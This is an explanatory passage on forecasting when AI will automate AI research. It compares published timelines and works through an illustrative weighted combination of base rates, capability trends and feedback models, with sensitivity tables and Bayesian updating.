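| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None stated |
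| Metaculus | July | First general AI system | October 2032 | None stated |

Much of the spread arises because the forecasts predict different events and assume different conditions. The institute's experts were forecasting when an AI would be better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder to achieve than automating AI research. Their median of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives by 2100. The panel gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, not 50%.

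However, some of the disagreement is real. Superintelligence requires more than a SAR, so Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence is close to a lower limit on his chance of a SAR over the same year. Kokotajlo's figure for automated research is higher, and Erdil's median is 13 years after the year Kokotajlo considers most likely. Erdil told Patel that they differ mainly on how likely better software alone is to keep research accelerating with a fixed supply of chips.

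The November forecasters had all seen METR's assessment, so their forecasts are not independent evidence. The May and July forecasts came before it and may be out of date, but they do not share its errors. OpenAI's target is the least useful as a forecast. The company may believe it, but a target also motivates staff and attracts investors, and OpenAI did not say how likely it was to succeed.

The conditions have also changed. Until August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had not made clear whether their forecasts assumed that nobody would slow AI down, though some of them had been assuming this. They now make the assumption explicit. Their earlier and later medians are therefore not perfectly comparable, even for the same milestone.

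### A worked combination

A single forecast has to combine the base rate, the capability trends and the models of feedback. In this example, the event is SAR by the end of 2027, and all the numbers are invented.

| Method | Chance of SAR by the end of 2027 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 0.2 |
| Capability trends | 30% | 0.4 |
| Feedback model | 60% | 0.4 |

The weights express how far the forecaster trusts each method. The combined chance is

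0.2 × 2% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.4 × 60% = 36%.

That figure assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If there is a 20% chance of a slowdown, and a slowdown would cut the probability to 10%, the final forecast is

0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 10% = 31%.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Low value | Forecast | High value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
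| Base rate | 0.3% | 31% | 10% | 32% |
| Capability trends | 10% | 25% | 50% | 38% |
| Feedback model | 20% | 18% | 80% | 38% |
| Chance of a slowdown | 5% | 35% | 50% | 23% |
| Chance of SAR despite a slowdown | 0% | 29% | 25% | 34% |

The feedback model affects the forecast most, but only because its plausible values are so far apart. Raising either the trend or the feedback estimate by 10 points adds the same 3 points to the forecast. Improving the feedback model is therefore more useful than improving the base rate, where a thirtyfold difference hardly changes the forecast. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. A forecaster convinced by this might lower the feedback estimate from 60% to 40%, which would reduce the final forecast from 31% to 25%.

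The weights matter about as much as any of the estimates. Weights of 0.6 on the base rate and 0.2 each on trends and feedback give a final figure of 17%, while weights of 0.1 on the base rate, 0.3 on trends and 0.6 on feedback give 38%. A forecaster can easily choose weights that produce the answer they already believed, so it is best to write the weights down before calculating the result. Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at the results while they chose their inputs, and admitted that they might still have been biased towards their existing views.

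Changing one input at a time also hides errors that the methods share. Both capability trends and feedback models rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score. If those tasks are a poor guide to research, the trend estimate might fall to 15% and the feedback estimate to 20%. Together, these changes would lower the final forecast to 14%, which is further than any single change in the table lowers it.

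The result also depends on the averaging rule. A weighted average of probabilities suits a forecaster who thinks one of the methods is right but doesn't know which. Some forecasters instead convert each probability to odds, take the weighted geometric mean and convert back. With the original inputs, that gives 28% before allowing for a slowdown, while the weighted average gives 36%.

The base rate has much more influence under this second rule. Raising it from 0.3% to 10% moves the result from 21% to 35%, but moves the ordinary average only from 36% to 38%. Averaging the odds treats a very low estimate as strong evidence against the event. But this base rate is low because it leaves out nearly everything people know about present AI, so the ordinary average is easier to defend here. A forecaster could instead start with the base rate and update it by Bayes' rule, but would then need a likelihood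 ratio for all the other evidence, which is no easier to estimate than the weights.

### What should change the forecast

A forecaster who decides in advance which news would matter is less likely to ignore a slow change or overreact to a dramatic report. For a forecast of SAR by the end of 2027, these developments should count:

| Development | What to change |
|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes its own analysis of the acceleration, with the earlier period it uses for comparison | The feedback estimate, up or down |
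| Another leading company finds a speed-up as large as Anthropic's and traces it to AI | The feedback estimate and its weight, up |
| AI's 80% time horizon on real work inside OpenAI starts to double every four months, or stays near its present level | The trend estimate, up or down |
| Researchers who posed a question accept an AI's independent answer to it as publishable work | The trend and feedback estimates, up |
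| Companies agree to a long pause, or abandon talks about one | The chance of a slowdown, up or down |

The forecaster can also use Bayes' rule to update the weights as new evidence arrives. Suppose Anthropic's pace in mid-2027 is still about twice the old one. The forecaster had given this a 70% chance if the base rate is the right guide, 60% if the trends are, and 20% if the feedback model is. Multiplying the old weights by these chances and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.30, 0.52 and 0.17. The combined chance falls from 36% to 27%, and the final forecast from 31% to 23%.

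If the pace had instead tripled, a result with chances of 5%, 10% and 50% under the three methods, the feedback model's weight would have doubled to 0.8 and the final forecast would have risen to 44%. Neither result would be conclusive, but a forecaster who wrote down those chances beforehand could not claim both results as confirmation.

The forecast should also fall as time passes without a SAR. Before the allowance for a slowdown, it was 36%. If a forecaster spreads that chance evenly over the 13 months from December 2026 to December 2027, and no SAR has appeared by the end of June 2027, the chance for the rest of the year is 21%. But someone who expects AI to speed up its own development would put most of the chance near the end. If three quarters of it is in the last six months, having no SAR by the end of June lowers the forecast only to 30%.
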